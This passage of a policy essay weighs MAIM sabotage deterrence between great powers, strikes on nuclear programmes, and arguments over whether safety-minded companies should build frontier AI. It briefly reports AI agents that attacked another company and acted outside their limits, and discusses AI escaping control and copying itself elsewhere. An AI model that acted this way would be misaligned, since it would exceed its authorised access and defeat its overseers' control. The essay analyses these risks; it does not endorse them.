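1. Spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by using insiders or hackers to spoil a training run so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Launch open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply.
4. Destroy data centres with missiles or other weapons.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

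Starting near the bottom gives the other side a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already in the position MAIM describes, without any treaty. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign AI companies, and military hackers prepare attacks on foreign computers. The biggest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Most AI companies have poor security, and damage to the chip supply chain could delay a project for months or years.

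That is a prediction. The paper also recommends that governments make the stand-off safer by discussing which projects they consider intolerable, putting data centres far from cities, and not fortifying them so heavily that rivals take alarm. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, tests the prediction by splitting it into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

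### What each power keeps and what it gives up

Under MAIM, the United States and China can both train new models, sell them and give them to their armies. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to compete harder in AI. Each government opposes only a lead that would leave it unable to resist the other, and must forgo such a lead itself, so the terms are more equal than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

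The rule also commits its American supporters to more than they may notice. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three authors, predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would react to an imminent American monopoly much as Washington would react to a Chinese one. An American official who accepts the rule must therefore accept that Chinese hackers could have a good reason to ruin a training run in Texas.

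This even-handedness applies only between great powers. The paper adds a policy of non-proliferation, under which states keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Threatening sabotage would do little to deter a group that has no data centre. Neither policy fits countries such as Brazil, which have no leading AI project and little ability to damage one. They would have to rely on the great powers to watch each other.

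MAIM is meant to supply the penalty that could turn an arms race into mutual restraint. The opportunist in the earlier example scored 4 for being the only state with the weapon, 3 if neither state had it and 1 if both did. Here, "building" means bidding for a decisive lead, and *q* is the chance that the rival wrecks the bid. If a wrecked bid leaves the opportunist with 1, the bid is worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. Mutual restraint, worth 3, is better whenever *q* is more than one third.

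Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, object that a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or a rival sabotages it, so the two outcomes are about equally bad. A sabotaged bid then scores 3, the same as restraint, and making the bid is worth 4 − *q*, which is never less than 3, so the opportunist may as well try.

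Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that ignored the warnings would have to pay for defences as well as repairs, and would prove its hostile intentions to everyone. That is plausible, but it means the threat has to include something worse than losing the project. The lower steps of the ladder deter a determined state mainly because harsher steps might follow.

### How far MAIM resembles MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
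|---|---|---|
| When the threatened state acts | After a nuclear attack begins | Before its rival has the capability |
| What it must detect | Missile launches or explosions | A training run or research effort that may look like any other |
| What the threat promises | Destruction of the attacker's society | Damage to a project, with worse to follow |
| What keeps it stable | Weapons that would survive a first strike | AI projects that stay visible and vulnerable |

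MAD makes a first strike pointless. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses this logic by relying on first strikes to keep order. During the Cold War, both superpowers felt safer when their missiles were in submarines that nobody could find. A country that dispersed or hid its AI projects would undermine MAIM, because its rivals could no longer be sure of stopping them.

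The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a partial precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose, since it left both superpowers' cities exposed to retaliation. But neither country agreed to leave its missiles exposed, whereas MAIM requires each country to leave the project it values most open to attack.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work, including reliable retaliation and a way to tell who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard, because a threat to disable a project can discourage a state from starting it even if the state would never learn who was responsible. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching aid and say MAIM is closer to what the United States has been doing to Iran's nuclear programme.

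### Attacks on nuclear programmes

They are right that this is the closer precedent, though they call it preemption. Strategists usually reserve that word for hitting an enemy who is about to attack. Destroying a capability that an enemy might misuse later is preventive, and has much less support in international law.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq never rebuilt it, but Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it, partly because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it hard for Iraq to use the reactor for a weapon unnoticed.

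Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, is the usual model for the secret steps on the ladder. The worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on enriching uranium. It also invested in its own hackers, whom American prosecutors later accused of attacking US banks.

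In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed scientists and military commanders. The United States then bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. American intelligence initially assessed that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, but the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

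The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in late February 2026, about eight months after the first round. The new war was much larger. Iran struck Israel and Gulf states that host American forces, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

These attacks all did damage, but the targets still knew how to rebuild, and after two of the attacks inspectors either knew less than before or faced a better-hidden programme. A country whose data centres had been bombed would still have its researchers, and probably copies of its models. It would also have a strong reason to hide its next project.

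A delay might be worth more in AI, though. Israel wanted to keep Iraq from ever getting the bomb, whereas MAIM only requires that no country get far ahead. If China is six months behind, an attack that sets American companies back six months would let it catch up. Russia couldn't use a delay to catch up, because it has no comparable project. It would have to keep attacking, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think a country in its position might prefer outright war.

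Iraq and Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American discussions in the 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme, but the United States held back and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a few weapons, but also held back. A strike on AI projects in the United States or China would be more like these two cases than the attacks on Iraq and Iran.

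No one offered Iraq or Iran a rule that applied to both sides, either. Israel, which almost certainly had nuclear weapons by 1981, did not concede that Iraq could bomb the Israeli reactor at Dimona. MAIM would remove that double standard by making both sides' projects fair targets, though exposing both to attack is an odd way to make the rule fair.

### Where the line is, and who can see it

The MIRI essay sets out seven conditions for deterrence to succeed:

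1. The rival can't do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. Others can tell when it crosses.
3. Everyone knows where the line is.
4. The state making the threat is able to carry it out.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The punishment outweighs what the rival would gain.
7. The rival pays attention to costs and benefits.

Abecassis finds MAIM weakest on the first three. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, but companies approach that point gradually. They already use AI for much of their programming, and each new model takes over a little more of the research. A state that advanced this gradually might never give its rival a clear reason to act. Better coding models also tend to be better at AI research, whether or not anyone intends it, and developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools.

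Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence often works even when red lines are vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would need to be. Delaney adds that Russia can't be certain what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but is still more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. If warnings fail to make the limit clear, the first small acts of sabotage would show a state that it had gone too far.

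The reply works better for electricity grids than for AI research. A hacker who takes down a grid knows that he has done something hostile. But letting models run more experiments each month is routine for an AI company, so its government might well see sabotage as aggression rather than as a warning. If Amodei is right, AI is already speeding up its own development, yet neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly said how much automation it would tolerate.

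Even a precise line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. In 1949 American and British aircraft used specially designed paper filters to collect radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute expects that there will be no comparable tool for detecting superintelligence. It may also take time for anyone, including the developer, to realise what a new system can do.

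AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how American spies could misjudge China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might count every chip and miss a new algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model built with far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also points out that several companies may be working at once across many sites, and that a spy who can judge a rival's progress can probably also steal its secrets.

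That last problem makes MAIM's two policies conflict. Keeping dangerous models from terrorists requires good security, but the stand-off between great powers depends on foreign spies being able to get in. Delaney says that supporters of MAIM may have to oppose the highest level of security for AI companies. A company could in theory keep out criminals but not the Chinese state, although it is hard to see how its managers would know they had struck the right balance.

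Hendrycks and Khoja want to gradually replace spying with inspections and tools such as chips that can report their location. They think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept this. The MIRI essay argues that this reasoning is circular, because a state needs a credible threat to gain access for inspections, but the threat isn't credible unless the state can already see what its rival is doing. Ordinary spying reveals something, so the argument isn't completely circular, but a government that starts with poor information will have to make its most dangerous decisions before inspections begin.

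### Too fast to stop, or too slow to matter

Arnold worries about a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. No government could detect that, check it and respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years, which would leave plenty of time to respond.

Mazarr objects for the opposite reason. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. A brilliant AI would still have to wait for biologists to run experiments and for factories to build what it designed. If so, no country would make the sudden leap that would justify bombing it.

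Arnold and Mazarr can't both be right, and MAIM makes the most sense if both are wrong. Delaney notes that a very fast transition would take China by surprise, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. The threat of sabotage suits a transition at a speed between these, in which a country can pull ahead over months and its rivals can see it happening. That is a real possibility, but neither government can know in advance that the transition will happen at that speed.

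The fear behind MAIM also depends on superintelligence being able to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its rival is far from powerless. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to one another. To prevent retaliation, even a very capable AI would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher. Modern War Institute expects AI to help those who hide weapons as well as those who look for them. For example, it could run fleets of underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. Governments may still act on their fears. Chinese leaders who were 90% sure that their missiles would survive might think the remaining 10% risk justified a cyberattack.

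### Escalation, and the case for leaving rivals alone

Secret sabotage is unlikely to stop a rich country's AI programme for good. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. Data centres use different kinds of computers, so a worm that destroys one kind may leave others untouched. Operators can also switch off the power before the worm spreads. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI, but in his experience this only slowed both sides down.

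A government that wanted to do more would have to escalate. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. In a commentary, he, Rehman and Mueller warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with growing paranoia and might start a war by mistake. They add that each country would have an incentive to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked, it could then prevent the attack.

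Hendrycks and Khoja say critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that if a country is about to gain the power to crush its rivals, those rivals will consider attacking it whether or not anyone has published a theory about it. Discussing the possible steps of escalation beforehand would at least make a panicked jump to the most extreme ones less likely. They describe a bid for dominance as the aggressive act and sabotaging it as self-defence.

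They have a point about panic, but a government that adopts MAIM acts differently from one that doesn't. It prepares attacks and leaves its own data centres exposed. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while the United States disperses and hardens its data centres and tries not to fall behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar approach, which would also make American AI harder to disrupt without slowing it down. If a decisive leap in AI is possible, this approach protects whoever is making it. If no such leap is possible, MAIM risks starting a war to prevent something that could not happen.

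Abecassis would keep the threat of sabotage but have it triggered much earlier, by the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders could see a violation and would have longer to respond. But countries would have to give up some useful AI as well as dangerous AI, so they could no longer develop AI more or less as they liked.

### If the danger is an AI that nobody controls

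An AI system might not share its owner's aims. The Modern War Institute says that nuclear weapons pose no equivalent problem and that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people. MAIM applies a theory about governments that threaten one another to a technology that might escape the control of all of them.

The fear of losing control of AI strengthens the threat of sabotage in one respect. A state that fears a rival's victory may hope to steal the winning model or catch up later, but neither would protect it from an AI that no one controls. Hendrycks and Khoja say even a country's allies would have reason for grave concern if it began a recursion. If the United States began one, governments that would otherwise side with it might support China, or at least not object to its threat.

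The danger of losing control of an AI doesn't depend on who is ahead. A project in second place could lose control, especially if it cut corners to catch up, and so could the threatening state's own project. A government that bombs a rival's data centre out of this fear has the same reason to stop its own project, or at least to base its threat on dangerous methods, whichever project uses them. A rule against decisive leads would still let two evenly matched countries create the same uncontrollable AI at the same time.

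The threat may also fail to influence those who cause the danger. Leaders who are confident they can control their AI won't think they are risking a catastrophe, though they may still fear an attack. Once an AI has escaped, threatening the government that built it achieves little, and bombing the data centre may come too late if copies are running elsewhere.

Secret sabotage could make such an escape more likely. The Modern War Institute warns that corrupted data or false signals might damage the features that keep an advanced AI aligned with its operators' wishes. A Chinese hacker trying only to make an American model less capable might make it less obedient, and the Americans might not notice. If loss of control is the main worry, cutting off the electricity is safer for everyone than tampering with the training, though more openly hostile.

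An AI acting on its own could also be mistaken for a saboteur. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July 2026 were not acting on US government orders. If they had broken into a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government could easily have mistaken the attack for the second or third step on the American ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can disrupt a project whether or not the victim knows who did it, but the victim still has to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom.

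## Companies that build the technology they warn about

A government that sabotaged AI projects would mostly be attacking private companies, and the heads of several of those companies say the technology could be catastrophic. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. All three companies have kept training more capable models. They usually defend this by arguing that others will build powerful AI anyway, and Anthropic has set out that argument most fully.

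### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on how its models should behave. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. It adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI quite differently.

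Amodei defended the premise in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month. He wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because the recipe for powerful AI is so simple. If one company doesn't build it, he argued, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

Even if he is right, it follows only that Anthropic's absence would change little. To justify taking part, the company also needs its presence to make things better, and its supporters suggest several ways in which it might:

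- Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models to study. This was the main argument of Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023).
- Rivals may copy good safety practices once a successful competitor has shown that they are affordable.
- Legislators pay more attention to a company at the frontier than to one that has left it.
- If a careful company is ahead at the critical moment, a careless one isn't.

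A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate has taken place, estimated that the world spends about $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. He argued that a company adding a billion dollars to each would multiply safety spending many times over but hardly change spending on capabilities. The figures are rough, and spending more on safety research doesn't guarantee results, but someone who accepts this argument could think the AI race is dangerous and still want another careful company to join it.

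The defence can hold even if Anthropic's own work is dangerous. One employee who works on making its models more capable wrote that he thought his work reduced extinction risk on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was "a horrible mistake". Someone who reasons this way accepts that he may be contributing to a disaster, but thinks the alternative is probably worse.

### The argument on LessWrong

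In 2025 the campaigner Mikhail Samin wrote on LessWrong that nobody at Anthropic had a credible plan for controlling an AI much smarter than people. He argued that engineers in any other dangerous field would stop shipping a product if their chief executive thought it might well wipe out humanity. The long dispute that followed included an explicit comparison with nuclear weapons.

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models. He defended the possibility of a plan like Anthropic's, in which a company becomes prominent in AI and uses its influence to get better norms and laws, but said he wasn't defending Anthropic's actual conduct. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, took the other side. He held that racing to build something likely to cause extinction is wrong even if the consequences seem favourable, and that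 all the leading AI companies were doing this.

Nanda used the example of nuclear weapons to argue that Pace's rule would require too much. He thought it was terrible for a country to have nuclear weapons, since a provocation or a false alarm could lead to a nuclear winter. He wanted nuclear states to promise never to use them first, and to disarm together. But he opposed one country disarming alone, because that would leave it vulnerable to the others. Pace's rule seemed to require a country to do this, so Nanda asked Pace whether he accepted that consequence.

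Pace largely did. He wasn't sure that nuclear winter was a serious threat to humanity's existence, but if he believed it was, disarming alone might well be the ethical thing to do. At the least, he said, a country in that position should campaign openly and aggressively for mutual disarmament. He added that he would probably consider it quite ethical for an AI company to campaign openly to make AI development illegal.

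Pace argued that if several people plan to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. Nanda preferred the comparison to a surgeon who operates on a dying patient, because the operation adds a risk but lowers the patient's overall chance of dying. Pace replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. Samin made the same point about the public, many of whom have never used an AI product, let alone agreed to risk their lives for one.

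Pace and Nanda both thought consequences matter in the end, but Pace wanted firm rules because people calculate consequences badly, especially when they have a reason to want a particular answer. He compared the AI companies to a general who insists that war is inevitable and therefore never takes responsibility for starting one. Nanda answered that people developed these rules in ordinary life, where doing nothing usually turns out all right, and that refusing to act is not obviously safe when a catastrophe may happen anyway. He also said he would call a developer highly reckless if it alone could cause extinction and it could simply stop.

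Pace allowed two possible exceptions, though he considered them morally murky at best. A company might build the technology if it loudly told everyone that the machine could destroy the world and that they should shut the whole industry down, and lobbied seriously for this. Or it might study dangerous AI if it never developed or released anything at the frontier, and its employees promised not to do so elsewhere. Nanda took this to mean that they agreed in principle and differed only on how good the reasons had to be. Others in the thread disagreed. One said that a company that publicly asks to be stopped is doing something like asking society for consent, which is different from expecting good consequences.

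Pace's first exception is close to the test for a reluctant holder of nuclear weapons, which is whether it builds them only because its rivals do and would accept a ban on everyone. Nanda was willing to hold Anthropic to a related standard, that it should act in ways that would leave the world much better off if every company did the same. By the end, Pace and Nanda agreed more about what a company should say in public than about whether it may build AI.

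Nanda's example is weaker for a company than for a country. A state that disarms alone may be attacked or blackmailed by states that don't. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI would gain customers but would not attack anyone. Keeping its models also would not let Anthropic deter an AI that had escaped someone else's control. Having a frontier model might help it detect or resist such an AI, but that is a claim about research, which the history of nuclear deterrence doesn't support. The nuclear comparison does show that ordinary morality allows some people to hold something dangerous because others hold it, but whether this applies to an AI company depends on what the company can do with its models.

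### Built to keep, or built to sell

Samin raised a different objection in a related discussion. A country wants the bomb if its adversary has one, and once both are armed, neither wants to use it. AI companies have no such reason to stop. He imagined a world in which anyone who sets off the largest explosion so far wins a prize of gold, but any explosion above some unknown size will ignite the atmosphere and kill everybody. The companies keep building bigger bombs because each one earns them more gold.

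Samin has identified a real difference between nuclear weapons and AI. A nuclear power can stop building warheads once it has enough to survive an attack and retaliate, but an AI company that stops improving its models loses its customers within a year or two. The nuclear danger comes from holding weapons for a long time, whereas Samin sees each advance in AI as a new and bigger gamble.

Another commenter replied that this wouldn't excuse the maker of the bomb. He imagined Alice and Bob each building a device with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Otherwise, Alice's device would cure cancer, while Bob's would sit unused and keep the peace. He doubted that people with ordinary moral views would be furious with Alice but forgive Bob because he never meant to set his off. He also doubted that the American government had built the first atomic bombs intending not to use them, and it dropped two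 within a month of the first test.

The reply works if the two risks are equal. In that case, the purpose of the device affects only the benefits, and Alice's may be larger. But Samin's main claim was that commercial pressure keeps raising the risk. Bob builds one device, while Alice must build a more powerful one every few months. If each of hers carried an independent 10% risk of disaster, the total risk after five would be about 41%. The comparison then depends on how many devices Alice will build and whether anyone can stop her.

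### How much a cautious company has to change

Suppose that existing AI companies together have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new, more careful company enters with an independent 2% risk of its own. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is 0.80 × 0.98, or 78.4%. The total risk has risen from 20% to 21.6%, even though the newcomer's risk is only a tenth of its rivals' combined risk.

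Its entry lowers total risk only if it also makes its rivals safer. Call their new level of risk *r*. The chance of escape must exceed 80%, so (1 − *r*) × 0.98 must be greater than 0.80, and *r* must be below about 18.4%. The newcomer's research, example and lobbying therefore have to remove about 1.6 percentage points, or a twelfth, of everybody else's risk. The requirement rises quickly if the company is less safe than it thinks:

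| The newcomer's own risk | It must bring its rivals' risk below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% |
| 2% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 11.1% |

One good method for catching deceptive models might reduce the risk by a twelfth if every company adopted it. But competition from the newcomer could raise the risk by making its rivals hurry. If they cut corners and their risk rose to 21%, the total risk would be 22.6%.

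Assuming that companies fail independently overstates the risk the newcomer adds. If nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, several companies may fail for the same reason, and in some of the cases where the newcomer fails, a rival would have failed anyway. If that were true in every case, the newcomer would add nothing to the total risk of disaster, though it might still make the disaster happen sooner.

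Frontier AI companies often see themselves as the careful newcomer. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google's lead in 2015, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety. If five such companies enter, each with an independent 2% risk, they add almost 10% in total and must together bring the original rivals' risk down to about 11.5%. Each company could reasonably expect that a small improvement in its rivals would be enough, even though the group needed a large one.

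A different calculation, posted on LessWrong, starts with someone at Anthropic who thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% if another company does. Working at Anthropic then seems to halve the risk. But a reply pointed out that other companies may still build their own AI after Anthropic succeeds. If Anthropic and another company both build it and the risks are independent, the combined risk is 40.5%. Anthropic halves the risk only if its success prevents the more dangerous projects from going ahead. It would have to persuade its competitors to stop, have them outlawed, or overpower them, and a company that said it could overpower its competitors would alarm every government described in the previous section.

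### What could show that the bet is paying off

Nobody can measure the difference between a 20% and an 18.4% chance of something that has never happened, so outsiders have to look for signs that rivals behave better because Anthropic exists.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, in which it promised to match its safeguards to its models' abilities, was probably the best early sign of its influence on other companies. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had asked the leading companies for such policies before its November 2023 AI summit, and outside researchers had been promoting the idea, so Anthropic's example was only one possible cause.

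A company can also adopt a policy similar to another's without doing the same things. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt discussed Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, and worried that Anthropic might not have complied with its own security rules. He thought other companies' policies were mostly worse. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to be able to help with weapons of mass destruction, and they had much weaker protections. He did not think the existential risk from those models was high. His comparison supports the claim that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals, but it is some evidence against the claim that they would follow its lead, which is the claim that matters in the example above.

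The record on legislation is mixed. In 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that the bill could bring multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations and hurt smaller companies. The bill's author, Alex Bores, answered that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on training, and called the warning about fines scaremongering. But Anthropic endorsed a California safety law that September. When Bores later ran for Congress, a political group that Anthropic funds reported spending $500,000 supporting him, while one backed by people at OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $2 million opposing him.

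The premise that others would build it almost as fast can also be checked against evidence. One commenter guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later, because most other developers were copying them. He gave the example of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Many people had been thinking about that approach, but companies put vast sums into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Another comment made the same argument about individuals. If Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model, had worked on something else, others might have taken much longer than a month to find the idea.

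These are guesses, and they concern all three leaders stopping together. One company's departure would probably have a smaller effect. Pace thought it could still be large, because a company that gave up billions of dollars to avoid causing extinction would make many people take the danger seriously. There is no precedent to check that against. But it is hard to argue both that one company makes no difference and that the same company, by staying, can change the whole industry's behaviour.

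### Promises and pauses

When Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022, it chose not to release it immediately. *Core Views on AI Safety* explained that the company didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and had started offering Claude publicly only once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. By March 2024, Anthropic was advertising Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors on most common tests. A company that needs billions of dollars to stay at the frontier can't easily sell a product it deliberately keeps behind its competitors'.

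Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The company dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new position follows from the defence. If a careless rival would overtake Anthropic during a pause, the pause would only remove the careful company from the front. Withdrawing the promise was also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it. But the original pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on what competitors did. Under the new rule, only a company with a clear lead could be required to pause, so if every developer adopted it, none would have to stop in a close race.

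Such a rule is weaker than conditional restraint because it depends on who is ahead, not on whether rivals have stopped. It also differs from the usual nuclear position. A nuclear power keeps its arsenal because its rivals have arsenals, but it doesn't usually claim that it must also test a more dangerous weapon each year with whatever safeguards are ready.

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work, which complicated the idea that no company could risk stopping. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that in August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it would stop training, testing and running its most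 capable models with access to tools until it was confident of better safeguards. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved a model planned for release in October.

These pauses followed incidents in which the companies' own AI agents had acted outside their limits, so the companies were responding to a danger they could already see. The pauses were also short, and the published accounts don't suggest that either company waited for its competitors to stop as well. That is evidence against the strongest version of the defence, in which a pause by one company is always pointless, but not evidence that a company could stop for years. A leader loses a small part of its advantage by stopping for a few weeks, and investors may forgive a delay that prevents another embarrassing accident.

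The pauses are also weak evidence of careful leadership, since OpenAI has the longest list of them and acted because of its own failures. Anthropic has a better claim to credit for what happened after Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let in independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

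Altman probably would not have responded so quickly if a professor had written the same essay. This is the clearest case so far of the kind of influence Nanda had in mind. However, Altman's promise was about access for evaluators, and endorsing pacing requires little of a company until somebody specifies how fast development should go.

Amodei's view also changed. In January he called substantially slowing the technology untenable, and by September he was proposing ways to do it. If the leading companies can agree on a pace, their AI was less inevitable than the defence assumed. Critics had asked for something like this in 2025. Samin wrote that if people at Anthropic believed their technology had a double-digit chance of killing everyone, they should say so and ask the government to prevent everyone, themselves included, from building it. Amodei now asks the government to slow everyone down,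 which brings him nearer to Pace's first exception. But he still wants American companies to stay ahead, and he doesn't ask anyone to shut the industry down.

### The bomb that Germany did not build

The physicist Leo Szilard is the obvious historical test of this defence, because he helped start the race for the atomic bomb for much the same reason. He worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, as a refugee from Germany, and assigned a patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, after German chemists had split the uranium atom, he asked physicists in other countries not to publish experiments that might help someone make a bomb. His attempt failed because one laboratory, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway.

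In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. His fear was reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists, and its army was soon paying for uranium research. It would have been horrifying if Hitler had been the only leader with the weapon. But the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war, and the programme stayed small. The Americans didn't know this when they began building on an enormous scale.

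Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whose wife was trapped in Poland after the German invasion, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By late 1944 Rotblat had learned that Germany had given up trying to make a bomb. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he left at Christmas.

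As far as anyone knows, Rotblat was the only scientist who left on those grounds. He remembered that his colleagues' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan and save American lives, and some agreed the project should have ended but feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Szilard spent that July collecting signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first announcing terms and giving it a chance to surrender. Seventy scientists signed, but it never reached President Truman.

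The Manhattan Project began as a response to Germany's programme but continued when that reason no longer applied. By 1945 the US government had spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people and found new uses for the weapon. Soviet spies at Los Alamos had also passed on enough information for the first Soviet bomb to copy an American design. The effort to build a bomb before Germany therefore helped the Soviet Union become a nuclear rival, and that rivalry later made it seem impossible to stop building weapons.

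An AI company can answer that its rivals are real. Rotblat could leave because the Germans had stopped working on a bomb, whereas anyone can use a competitor's latest AI model, and several Chinese companies publish theirs. So the premise that others will build the technology is much better supported today than in 1942. The analogy raises a greater worry about what companies would do if that premise weakened. Anthropic's founders were first concerned about other American laboratories, and Amodei now relies heavily on the danger of China getting ahead. Both concerns can be sincere, but if a new rival can always replace the old one, nothing a company learns about any one rival will ever be a reason to stop.

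Employees who accept the defence could protect themselves against this by deciding beforehand what would change their minds. The nearest equivalent to the news Rotblat received would be a verified Chinese slowdown, or good evidence that Anthropic's releases were making its competitors hurry more than its research was making them safer. Rotblat had such a condition when he arrived at Los Alamos, and he acted on it within about a year. Most of his colleagues seem to have started with the same condition but become interested in the test by the time it was met.

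## Using AI while opposing its further development

Most people who use AI never train a model, and some of them want governments to stop anyone from training more powerful ones. The nuclear comparison does little to help them, because nobody uses a bomb for ordinary work. Siegler writes in *AI Am Become Death* that a nuclear weapon has one purpose, destruction, or two if deterrence counts. He adds that even people who think AI could end humanity accept that it has good uses.

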